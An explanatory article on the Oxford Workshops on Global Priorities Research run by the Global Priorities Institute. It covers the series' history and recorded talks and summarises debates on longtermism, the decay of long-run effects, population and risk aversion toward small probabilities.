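# The Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research and its recorded talks

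## What is the workshop, and which of its talks were recorded?

The Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research is a series of academic meetings, most of them two days long, where philosophers, economists and psychologists discuss how limited resources can do the most good. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford began the series in March 2019 and held its last workshop in December 2024, some months before the institute closed. Two of its philosophers then announced a 16th workshop for June 2026. Recordings of at least twelve talks are public. For most of the others, only a title, an abstract or a later paper is available.

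### The institute and its subject

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, which gives no reason for the closure. Its staff worked in philosophy, economics and psychology on unresolved questions that matter to anyone trying to do the most good, and tried to interest other academics in those questions, which few then studied. The founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. IAI's *Hilary Greaves*, a speaker profile on a debate website, dates her term from 2017 to 2022, starting a year before the institute says it opened. The profile also names the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, as the institute's backer.

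Global priorities research is the academic study of how to use limited resources to do the most good, judged impartially, so that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. In GPI's research agenda, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues point out that the world has too few resources to solve all its problems, so anyone who wants to improve it as much as possible has to choose. Part of that choice is cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems, such as poverty, pandemics or AI risk, to decide which should get more resources. A charity that compares two malaria programmes is making a narrower comparison, because it has already chosen to work on malaria.

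Longtermism is the view that the best actions are mainly those with the best effects on the very long-run future. The usual argument for it is that the future could contain far more people and other sentient beings than are alive now. Longtermism is a stronger claim than that future people matter. Someone could agree that they matter but think that nearer effects decide what is best, because nobody can foresee what an action today will do in a thousand years. Longtermists often give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

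Many of the talks also rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 10 lives. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 50,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The first has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10 lives, and the second has an expected value of 0.001 × 50,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 50 lives. By this measure the second programme is five times better, although it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody.

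### The series

The dates below come from the Global Priorities Institute's list of the first fifteen workshops, *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, except where a workshop's own page corrects it. A dash marks a workshop with no known list of speakers.

| No. | Date | Place | Notable speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–19 March 2019 | Oxford | Hilary Greaves, Christian Tarsney, Toby Ord, Philip Trammell |
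| 2 | 1–2 July 2019 | Oxford | William MacAskill, Olle Häggström, Roger Crisp, Lucius Caviola |
| 3 | 12–13 December 2019 | Oxford | William MacAskill, Anders Sandberg, Eva Vivalt, Dean Spears |
| 4 | 16–17 March 2020 | Cancelled | – |
| 5 | 7–8 December 2020 | Online | – |
| 6 | 17–19 March 2021 | Online | – |
| 7 | 23–25 June 2021 | Online | Robert Pindyck, David Thorstad, Jacob Nebel |
| 8 | 6–8 December 2021 | Online | Lara Buchak, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, Jeff Sebo, John Quiggin |
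| 9 | 21–22 March 2022 | Oxford | – |
| 10 | 27–28 June 2022 | Oxford | Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Jeff Sebo, Timothy Williamson |
| 11 | 5–6 December 2022 | Oxford | Richard Yetter Chappell, Jonathan Birch, Vincent Conitzer |
| 12 | 19–20 June 2023 | Keble College, Oxford | Holden Karnofsky, Alan Hájek, Vincent Conitzer, Jeff Sebo |
| 13 | 4–5 December 2023 | Oxford | Jeffrey Sanford Russell, Hayley Clatterbuck, Kevin Kuruc |
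| 14 | 13–14 June 2024 | St Anne's College, Oxford | Charles I. Jones, Tomi Francis, Joshua Lewis |
| 15 | 9–10 December 2024 | Oxford | Loren Fryxell |
| 16 | 23–24 June 2026 (announced) | Schwarzman Centre, Oxford | 23 speakers, by affiliation only |

The first workshop was small and open only to invited guests. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI workshop on longtermism* lists 16 talks in the philosophy faculty's building, an hour's walk on the first afternoon, and a session of quick pitches for future research on the second day. GPI organised the second workshop with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and it had about 30 talks. At the third, GPI devoted the whole second day to predicting and influencing the far future.

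The 4th workshop was due in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain. GPI cancelled it and held the next four online. The 5th and 8th ran for three hours each afternoon. The master list dates the 5th to 7–9 December 2020, but GPI's *5th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* schedules it for Monday 7 and Tuesday 8 December only. The workshop returned to Oxford for the 9th, which the list dates to 20–21 March 2022. GPI's *9th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* has it starting on Monday 21 March, which is more plausible because the 20th was a Sunday.

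The 10th workshop met in person, although the heading of GPI's *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* similarly mislabels it as online. Swapcard's *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, the event's page on a conference app, gave participants instructions for joining the venue's wifi and finding Covid tests in their hotel.

### Who spoke, and who could attend

Attendance was mainly by invitation throughout, though GPI often ran application rounds too. Prospective speakers filled in a form asking what they might talk about and how it related to global priorities. For the themed day of the 3rd workshop, GPI also put out an open call for papers, listed on PhilEvents as *CFP*, with a deadline of 1 September 2019.

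The Global Priorities Institute's stated criteria for selecting participants included genuine interest in the field, academic record, fit with the topics, and a balance of disciplines and demographic groups. Smaller workshops favoured experienced researchers because the field had so many junior ones, but undergraduates and graduate students could still apply. For the 12th and 14th workshops, applicants paid no fee, and some money was available for people who could not otherwise come.

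The participants were chosen partly for their interest in the subject, so their views are a poor guide to what philosophers or economists in general believe. They did include sceptics, though. Spears, an economist, spoke about arguments for short-termism at the 3rd workshop, and Rachell Powell argued at the 12th that useful predictions over evolutionary timescales are not feasible.

At the first workshop, GPI held the talks from all disciplines in one room. Greaves opened with the philosophical case for longtermism, and Lennart Stern followed with an economic growth model in which society can spend money to reduce the risk of extinction. As the programmes grew, GPI ran talks in parallel. GPI's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists two parallel sessions on one afternoon, each on mixed subjects. The *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists up to five at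 once, and a keynote by the economist Robert Pindyck on climate and other catastrophes.

The 12th workshop was the largest with a full programme. GPI's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists 38 talks, along with panels and a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GPI's funder, about which questions academics could help to answer. Some of its parallel sessions were symposia on a single subject, such as falling birth rates, or the moral and legal standing of insects and AI systems. The split by discipline was clearest six months later, in GPI's *13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, where everyone met together in the mornings and economists and philosophers had separate programmes in the afternoons.

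Psychologists had taken part in the workshop since at least July 2019, when Lucius Caviola spoke on how people judge human extinction. But GPI's standard description of the event named only philosophy and economics until 2024, when GPI's *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* added psychology.

### The institute's other workshops

GPI's history credits the institute with 20 academic workshops but does not list them. Of the fifteen numbered ones, fourteen took place. The events menu on the website of the Global Priorities Institute shows five other gatherings that might count:

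- a workshop on the economics of catastrophe in June 2019;
- student workshops in June 2022 and June 2023;
- a workshop in August 2022 on longtermism and non-consequentialist moral philosophy, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on more than its results;
- an event on economic theory and global prioritisation in 2023.

That makes 19. The twentieth could be the cancelled 4th, the themed day of the 3rd, or something missing from the menu.

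Some of these events overlapped with the numbered series. According to GPI's *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)*, the 2023 student workshop was for students from underrepresented groups, who attended the 12th workshop during their four days in Oxford and had individual coaching on their research and careers. Separately from the workshops, GPI ran two annual public lectures, one in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit and the other in memory of the economist Tony Atkinson. The Parfit lecture has continued since GPI closed, and the University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures* lists the Uehiro Oxford Institute as its new host.

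### The 16th workshop

GPI closed during the eighteen months between the 15th workshop and the date set for the 16th. *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, a notice on the philosophy conference calendar PhilEvents, invited applications by 17 May 2026 for a meeting on 23–24 June. The PhilEvents calendar file lists the organisers as Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who had worked at GPI and spoken at several earlier workshops.

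The planned subjects were the possible arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) and the ethical problems it would bring, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and how much long-term effects should influence present decisions. The notice describes the talks as philosophical and does not mention economics or psychology. It lists 23 speakers by affiliation, without names. The affiliations include the London School of Economics, Vanderbilt University and Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems. The notice was posted before the event, so it shows only what was planned. No programme or recording of the meeting has been found.

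### The recorded talks

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists ten recorded workshop talks in its online catalogue. Two more recordings are not in the catalogue. Benjamin Tereick's talk is on GPI's longer *All Videos* page, and the *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* page links to a recording of Chappell's talk.

| Workshop | Recorded talks | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|
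| 10th, June 2022 | Teruji Thomas, "The Multiverse and the Veil"; Hilary Greaves, "On the desire to make a difference" | Video on GPI's YouTube channel, transcripts on GPI's website, audio on the EA Talks podcast |
| 10th, June 2022 | Jeff Sebo, "Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds" | GPI's website; audio on EA Talks |
| 10th, June 2022 | Benjamin Tereick, "Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts" | GPI's website, with transcript |
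| 11th, December 2022 | Richard Yetter Chappell, "Moral Importance" | Link in the workshop's programme |
| 13th, December 2023 | Jeffrey Sanford Russell, "Infinite Futility"; Hayley Clatterbuck, "Difference making risk aversion"; Kevin Kuruc, "Population Flows and the Speed of History" | GPI's website |
| 14th, June 2024 | Tomi Francis, "Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms"; Charles I. Jones, "Population and Welfare"; Joshua Lewis, "It Only Takes One" | GPI's website |
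| 15th, December 2024 | Loren Fryxell, "Infinite Ignorance" | GPI's website |

EA Talks is a podcast of lectures connected with effective altruism, a social movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

GPI's video pages mix these talks with many others: memorial lectures, an online seminar series from June 2020, and speeches at effective altruism conferences. The different kinds are easy to confuse. For instance, Russell also gave a Parfit lecture, "Problems for Impartiality", which is a different talk from "Infinite Futility". A video of the philosopher Theron Pummer is dated 12 June 2024, the day before the 14th workshop began and the day of that year's Parfit lecture.

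At the first workshop, in March 2019, Greaves spoke on the case for longtermism and Tarsney on the difficulty of predicting the far future. Films of both philosophers speaking on the same subjects are online, but GPI's *Academic talks (GPI Researchers)* lists them as presentations at the institute in June 2019. The films are good evidence of what the two speakers thought that summer, but they are not recordings of the March workshop talks.

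Mogensen's film "What does the future ask of us?" may be a thirteenth workshop recording, or a separate film made on the day of his workshop talk. GPI's *All Videos* describes it as a presentation at the institute in December 2019. Elsewhere, the site dates it 12 December, the day he gave a talk with that title at the 3rd workshop.

Even with that one included, the recordings are a small, skewed sample. The twelve certain ones all date from June 2022 or later, and none comes from the 12th workshop. Full programmes survive for the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 11th and 12th workshops. They list about 120 talks in total, and only Chappell's has a link to a recording.

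Other programmes have gaps. The online agenda for the 10th workshop covers a single day and leaves out Greaves and Sebo, whose talks are on video. Only the first morning of the agenda for the 13th remains, so Clatterbuck and Kuruc are missing from it. The pages for the 7th and 8th have abstracts for two of the three days, and the page for the 14th has no agenda.

Later papers fill some of these gaps. Tarsney published his argument in the journal *Synthese* in 2023, and Greaves turned "On the desire to make a difference" into a 2024 article with Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill. But a paper can differ from the talk it was based on. At the 11th workshop, Greaves spoke about concepts of existential risk, while her 2024 article in *The Monist* is about concepts of existential catastrophe.

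## Can actions taken now predictably improve the far future?

Greaves opened the first workshop, in March 2019, by arguing that actions taken now can predictably improve the far future. Most people who spend money or make policy assume otherwise. In her abstract, in the Global Priorities Institute's programme, she said she would state a plausible longtermist claim and test it against different assumptions about facts, values and decisions under uncertainty. She and MacAskill set out the premises in full in a working paper that September.

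### The case for longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill begin their argument with the size of the future, assuming that the expected number of future people is at least 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵). A small chance of a long future is enough to reach that number. If civilisation lasted another billion years with 10 billion people per century, 10¹⁷ people would live, so a 1 per cent chance of this adds 10¹⁵ to the expected total.

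The argument's other starting premise is that all consequences matter equally, whenever they happen. This rules out pure time preference, valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. Without this premise the argument fails, because at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit in 1,000 years would count for less than one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

Greaves and MacAskill use these premises to work out how large an effect on the far future must be to outweigh near-term benefits. They take the near future to be the next 100 years. A 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years gives 10 million expected years, which is 100,000 times as long. An action aimed at the far future therefore does more good than the best near-term action if its average effect per year is more than 1/100,000 as large.

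None of this shows that anyone can have even that small an effect, and Greaves and MacAskill identify this as the main gap in the argument. They answer that the world can enter states that tend to last. Extinction is the clearest example because it is permanent. A donor who cannot identify a good project could also pay for research to find one.

Greaves and MacAskill revised the paper in 2021. The main changes included a new definition of the thesis and new sections on tiny probabilities and on how little we know about the future (Global Priorities Institute, 2021). The 2019 thesis covered "a wide class of decision situations", but *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) confines it to the most important decisions people face today. Greaves and MacAskill argue that, in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the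 far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares preventing extinction with distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. In its smallest scenario for the future, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10¹⁴ future lives. If extinction would forfeit all of them, $100 spent on preventing it would match the bednets by lowering the probability of extinction by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that rate, a billion dollars would have to lower it by only 1 in 400 million. The largest scenario, with digital minds across the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵ lives. The final version of the paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access Oxford University Press volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

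### How effects wash out

Later on the morning of Greaves's talk, the economist Julian Jamison gave one called "Washing out". He granted that the far future holds vastly more welfare than the near future, but denied that this settles where to act. According to his abstract, which the Global Priorities Institute published with the programme, the best actions are those aimed at the far future only if they meet four conditions:

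- they can plausibly change the future at all;
- their chance of doing so does not shrink exponentially with time;
- nobody, and no natural process, will push things back to where they were;
- the same change would not have happened anyway.

Jamison concluded that these conditions weaken the case for longtermism without defeating it, and that they should also affect which long-term projects people choose. For example, a campaign for a reform that most countries would adopt within fifty years anyway produces at most fifty years of benefit, however good the reform is.

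Dean Spears developed the point about reversal at the 3rd workshop, in joint work with Mark Budolfson. In their abstract in the Global Priorities Institute's *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019), they accept the moral premises of longtermism but observe that later generations will extend, ignore or undo whatever this one starts. They recommend investing in children's health and development, which does good now and gives the next few generations of decision-makers better health and skills. Their proposal is still partly longtermist, because it relies on those generations to look after the far future.

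### Tarsney's model

Tarsney put numbers on this kind of decay. His abstract for the first workshop describes one model. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the published paper, has two, one in which humanity settles other star systems and one in which it never does.

Both concern projects that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The benefit can be cancelled if a later catastrophe destroys that state, or if something else would have brought it about anyway. For instance, if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation. These two possibilities are close to Jamison's last two conditions. Tarsney combines the two kinds of event into a single yearly rate, r.

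Suppose a project yields a benefit worth v every year until some event ends it, and such events occur at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−rt), which falls towards zero as t grows. Summed over all future years, the expected value of the benefit is v/r. If the benefit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average, so its expected value is 1,000v.

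Space settlement changes the sum. Settlers who spread in all directions at a steady speed fill a growing sphere, and the volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius. If the value at stake in year t is a × t³, where a is a constant, the expected total is 6a/r⁴. Compare two values of r:

| Yearly rate r | Constant benefit, v/r | Benefit growing with the cube of time, 6a/r⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000v | 6 × 10¹² a |
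| 0.0001 | 10,000v | 6 × 10¹⁶ a |

Cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies the constant benefit by 10 and the growing one by 10,000.

Tarsney applies his full models to a choice between two grants of $1 million. One pays for vitamin A supplements, which save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other goes to reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour in that time to the goal. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he credits the grant with raising the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the comparison a hard test for longtermism.

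In the space model, settlement starts in the year 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million people. The results below show the value of the existential-risk grant as a multiple of the vitamin A grant's value.

| Yearly rate r | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
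| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00001 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 47.4 million | 0.012 |

With space settlement, the existential-risk grant does more good if r, the annual rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. This second threshold follows from v/r, where v is the grant's expected value per year. A 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preserving 6 billion years of healthy life annually is worth 0.00012 healthy years per year, which takes 83 million years to add up to 10,000.

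Tarsney finds it plausible, but not obvious, that the space threshold is met. He finds the Earth-bound threshold extremely demanding. The yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might by itself exceed it. But the Earth-bound result depends heavily on his cautious inputs. If the grant cut the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as today, a rate of 0.006 a year would be low enough.

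Nobody knows the value of r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 0.01, but he sees no clear reason to exclude values as low as 10⁻²⁰. One component is the rate at which alien civilisations arise, and plausible estimates of that rate span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He therefore averages over the possibilities. If space settlement has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, and r has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one in a million or lower if settlement happens, multiplying the 47.4 million in the table by both probabilities still leaves the existential-risk grant 47 times better than the vitamin A.

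Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for longtermism but does not refute it, provided one maximises expected value and accepts that the case may then rest on tiny probabilities. He adds that most of the benefit may come within thousands or millions of years, not billions. Preventing extinction, he argues, probably does better than reforming institutions or values, because later people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves.

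He models how long a difference would last much more carefully than whether anyone can make one. He admits that a critic could defend an even smaller effect for the grant, for instance if the world is too chaotic to predict a few centuries ahead. William D'Alessandro took up the rate at the 11th workshop. According to his Global Priorities Institute abstract, he asked which extinction risks would remain even if humanity had settled the galaxy and built advanced AI that shared its goals.

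### Which decisions, and which possibilities?

In his abstract for the 7th workshop, David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute, accepted that longtermism is plausible in the longtermists' main example, a donor who is free to support any cause. He denied that it covers most other decisions. In the related working paper, he argues that options with overwhelmingly good long-term effects are rare, so many choices will not include one.

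One consequence is what Thorstad calls the area challenge. A donor who has already decided to fund eye surgery, for example, may find that no option within that field has large and predictable effects in 1,000 years. The best choice is then the one that restores the most sight. His other challenge concerns options that people do not know they have. Even if an excellent long-term project exists, someone who has never thought of it cannot choose it.

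The best reply is to give up the wider claim. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill thought that their conclusion probably extended to many decisions within a single cause. In the 2021 version, they say that strong longtermism follows even if their conclusion holds in only three cases: a society free to spend money on any cause, an individual free to do the same, and an individual choosing a career. Thorstad's area challenge does not refute that version, though it makes longtermism a narrower thesis than many people suppose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney later acknowledged a similar gap between what the standard arguments establish and a more expansive view, and reached no firm conclusion on which is more plausible. Funding research partly answers the problem of unknown options, since a donor can choose to look for better projects before knowing what they are.

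Joe Roussos, another philosopher, raised a deeper problem at the same workshop. Longtermists usually reason as Bayesians, assigning a probability to each possibility and revising it as evidence comes in. But nobody can assign a probability to something they have never imagined. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute, Roussos argues that the further ahead people look, the more such possibilities could throw off their estimates. Someone in 1700 estimating the dangers of the 20th century could not have included nuclear war.

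The best reply is a theorem by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, which Roussos himself presented. They prove that a rational person cannot expect her degrees of belief to shift in any particular direction when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Her beliefs may well change, but she has no reason to adjust them now. Roussos still recommended caution, and he has a point, because the theorem concerns whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are accurate. However, his doubt does not by itself favour near-term projects, since an unforeseen possibility could make a long-term project better or worse than it looks.

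### How long do laws last?

Most of these arguments assume a rate of decay, but the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured one. His study, which he presented at the 12th workshop, follows the legal history of close state-level referendums in the United States since 1900. Close votes are useful because a proposal that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote probably had much the same support as one that gets 49.5 per cent, so any later difference between the two is mostly due to the result.

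According to Freitas-Groff's abstract, published by the Global Priorities Institute, proposals that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force a century later than proposals that narrowly failed. This figure accounts for both repeal and late adoption, two of Jamison's worries. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to political attention, since politicians tend to move on to other questions once voters have settled one.

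This is good evidence that an ordinary political choice can matter for a hundred years, but weak evidence about a thousand. Suppose the gap began at 100 percentage points, with every passed law in force and no failed one, and shrank at a constant rate to 40 over a century. That rate would be about 0.9 per cent a year, and after 1,000 years the gap would be a hundredth of a percentage point. Tarsney's space threshold is much lower, at 0.0135 per cent a year, though it applies to a different kind of project with far more at stake.

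The true rate probably falls over time, since legislators are likely to repeal the most fragile laws early and leave the durable ones. A few laws might then last much longer than this calculation suggests. But the states all survived the period, so the data include no collapse of a legal system, which might happen over a millennium. Only referendums held before the mid-1920s were a century old when Freitas-Groff spoke. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped doing any good.

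At the same workshop, the philosopher Ina Jäntgen argued that the usual scientific methods for studying long-run effects are poorly suited to showing that those effects persist. Researchers cannot tell from a single measurement whether an effect visible after 100 years is fading to zero or has settled at a lasting level. Her abstract is also on the Global Priorities Institute's page.

### More people, or the same people sooner?

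What happens now might also have a lasting effect on the size of the world's population. At the 12th workshop, Sangita Vyas presented projections in which any stable long-run population depends on when birth rates start rising back towards replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself. A delay would therefore leave a permanently smaller population. Her abstract for the Global Priorities Institute implies that if birth rates never rise, about four-fifths of all human births have already happened.

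The economist Kevin Kuruc asked whether a larger population at a given time means more people in total. He spoke on the subject at the 11th workshop and again a year later, in his recorded talk at the 13th. In the abstract of the first talk, on the Global Priorities Institute's page for that workshop, he argues that in standard growth models, under reasonable assumptions, faster population growth acts much like speeding up history, because more people make discoveries sooner, including dangerous ones.

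Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human activity causes extinction once people have lived a combined 1 trillion years. A population of 10 billion would reach that total in 100 years and a population of 5 billion in 200 years, but the total amount of life would be the same. Kuruc therefore finds that population growth is neutral if all extinction risk is man-made.

If a natural disaster strikes after 150 years, the larger population will already have had its trillion years of life, while the smaller one will have had only 750 billion. Speeding history up is therefore valuable if some of the risk comes with the passing of time, and the size of the benefit depends on how much of the total risk is natural. Tarsney's models do not cover this kind of benefit, because a faster history does not necessarily put the world into a different lasting state.

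In a talk that the Global Priorities Institute recorded at the 14th workshop, Stanford economist Charles Jones presented a measure of growth that counts the number of people as well as what each of them consumes. Economists usually measure growth by output or consumption per person, so a country that doubles its population at the same standard of living shows no growth.

The simplest version multiplies the number of people by their average welfare, so 1 per cent more people adds 1 per cent to the total. One per cent more consumption per person usually adds less, because extra spending matters less to people who already have a lot. If it raises each person's welfare by half a per cent, then 1 per cent more people is worth as much as 2 per cent more consumption per person. In a country where population grows by 1 per cent a year and consumption per person by 2 per cent, total welfare would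 then grow as much as if consumption per person alone grew by 4 per cent a year.

Under such a measure, population growth accounts for a large share of past progress, but this result holds only for those who agree that an additional person with a good life makes the world better. The measure also records welfare when people enjoy it, so it doesn't show whether a larger population now leads to more welfare in the far future. That still depends on the answer to Kuruc's question about where the risk of extinction comes from.

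## Should small chances of very large outcomes decide what we fund?

Even if people can improve the far future, any one donation is very unlikely to do so. Tarsney estimated that a $1 million grant would raise humanity's chance of survival by only 2 in 100 trillion. An expected-value calculation can still favour such a grant, and several workshop speakers asked whether that is a good enough reason to fund it.

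### Two kinds of risk aversion

In the talk *On the desire to make a difference* at the 10th workshop, Greaves said many people accept that reducing existential risk, for example through AI safety work, has the higher expected value, but still prefer to fund health programmes in poor countries. Many also like to split their donations. In a working paper of the same title, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a donor who thinks each of two charities has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good. If the chances are independent, giving everything to one charity leaves a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, while splitting the money cuts it to 25 per cent.

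People often explain both preferences as risk aversion. Greaves replies that only difference-making risk aversion explains them, which is reluctance to risk one's own actions achieving nothing or doing harm. Standard risk aversion concerns how good the world turns out to be, whoever is responsible.

The two can recommend opposite choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world will be worth 100 or 0, and someone can change these values to 90 and 11.

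| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| World if she acts | 90 | 11 | 50.5 |
| Difference she makes | −10 | +11 | +0.5 |

The action raises expected value by 0.5 and narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 100 to 79. Someone averse to risk about how the world turns out therefore has two reasons to act, but someone averse to risk about the difference she makes may refuse, because the action has a 50% chance of doing harm.

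A simple model of risk aversion gives the same result. It adds a quarter of the gap between the worse and better outcomes to the value of the worse one, where an expected-value calculation would add half. Acting scores higher than doing nothing (30.75 to 25) when measured by the state of the world, but lower (−4.75 to 0) when measured by her own effect.

This example does not show that refusing is a mistake, since only refusing keeps the chance of a world worth 100. Greaves and her co-authors therefore rely on a harder case, given here with one of their quantities set at 1. If the agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up worth 10 on heads and 21 on tails.

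Option A leads to a goodness level of either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and option B leads to either 10 or 21, also with equal probability. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels. But someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes may still choose A, because A is certain to add 10 and B may add nothing.

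Greaves's other argument involves two donors. Each can fund a safe programme, which saves 2 lives, or a risky one, which saves either 0 or 5 depending on a coin toss. The same toss decides both risky programmes, and exactly one of them succeeds. Two donors who choose safe programmes therefore save 4 lives between them, while two who choose risky ones are certain to save 5. If both donors worry about achieving nothing themselves, they may both choose safe programmes and save one life fewer. Greaves and colleagues admit that this argument is not conclusive. One possible objection is that neither donor can change what the other does.

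Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion is not pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. They do not conclude that it is always wrong, because it may express a wish for a meaningful life, though they doubt that this makes sense for people who seek meaning through benevolence. Their criticism does not apply to ordinary aversion to risk in the state of the world, which they note could either strengthen or weaken the case for preventing catastrophes. At the 6th workshop, the philosopher Lara Buchak argued for avoiding risk when choosing for others whose attitudes to it are unknown, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *6th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021).

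Some donors object more to unknown probabilities than to low ones. Researchers can run trials of bednets but not of ways to prevent extinction. Greaves answers that the total risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and that a grant to reduce it need not add to the uncertainty. But of the earlier arguments, only the one about two donors applies to unknown probabilities, and she allows that reluctance to act on them may be easier to defend.

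The article reached its final form as Greaves et al. (2024) in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

### Clatterbuck's defence

Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who has worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave a recorded talk on difference-making risk aversion at the 13th workshop. The Global Priorities Institute lists only the talk's title. In her written work, for which she thanks an audience at the institute, Clatterbuck accepts that difference-making risk aversion can lead people to choose dominated options. She disagrees with Greaves about whether this aversion can still matter morally.

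Her main example is a donor who moves millions from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms, despite thinking the insects have only a 1 per cent chance of being sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). An onlooker might protest that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. The onlooker isn't worried about the meaning of anyone's life, so the attitude isn't always self-regarding, contrary to what Greaves and colleagues suppose.

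Clatterbuck also suggests that people can estimate their own effects much better than the total value of the world, so caution about those effects might be a useful rule of thumb, though she doubts the rule would work reliably. She offers other possible grounds for this caution, such as the idea that causing something good is worth more than merely making it likely.

The insect example is a good reply to the charge of self-absorption, but it does not answer the case of options A and B, because A gives the world worse prospects whoever chooses it. The two sides disagree less when the relevant effect is a group's. Clatterbuck observes that a community averse to risk in its joint effect can accept more long shots than a single donor can. Greaves and colleagues agree that the two donors would escape their trap if they cared about what they achieved together. But they ask why the group should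 include only two people. If it includes everyone, caring about the joint effect begins to look like ordinary benevolence.

How a donor defines making a difference can greatly change the value they assign to projects with a small chance of success. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes a formal model, built with Clatterbuck, in which work on existential risk has value only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If such a model squares the probability of success, a 1 in 100 million chance counts as 1 in 10 quadrillion. A project with that chance would then have to save 10 quadrillion lives if it worked, rather than 100 million, to match saving one life for certain. A donor who counts lowering the probability of catastrophe as making a difference in itself avoids this penalty.

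### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In decision theory, fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain modest good. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) defines a theory as fanatical if, for every finite value v and every probability p above zero, there is some finite value V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit, because any V above v/p is large enough. For example, a 1 in a billion chance of saving more than 1 trillion lives would be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes a matching claim about harm, that for any given bad outcome, a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse.

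The philosopher Jacob Barrett rejected fanaticism at the 12th workshop. In his abstract, published by the Global Priorities Institute, he says that people should discount tiny probabilities of enormous value, and that the boundary between probabilities small enough to discount and the rest is vague.

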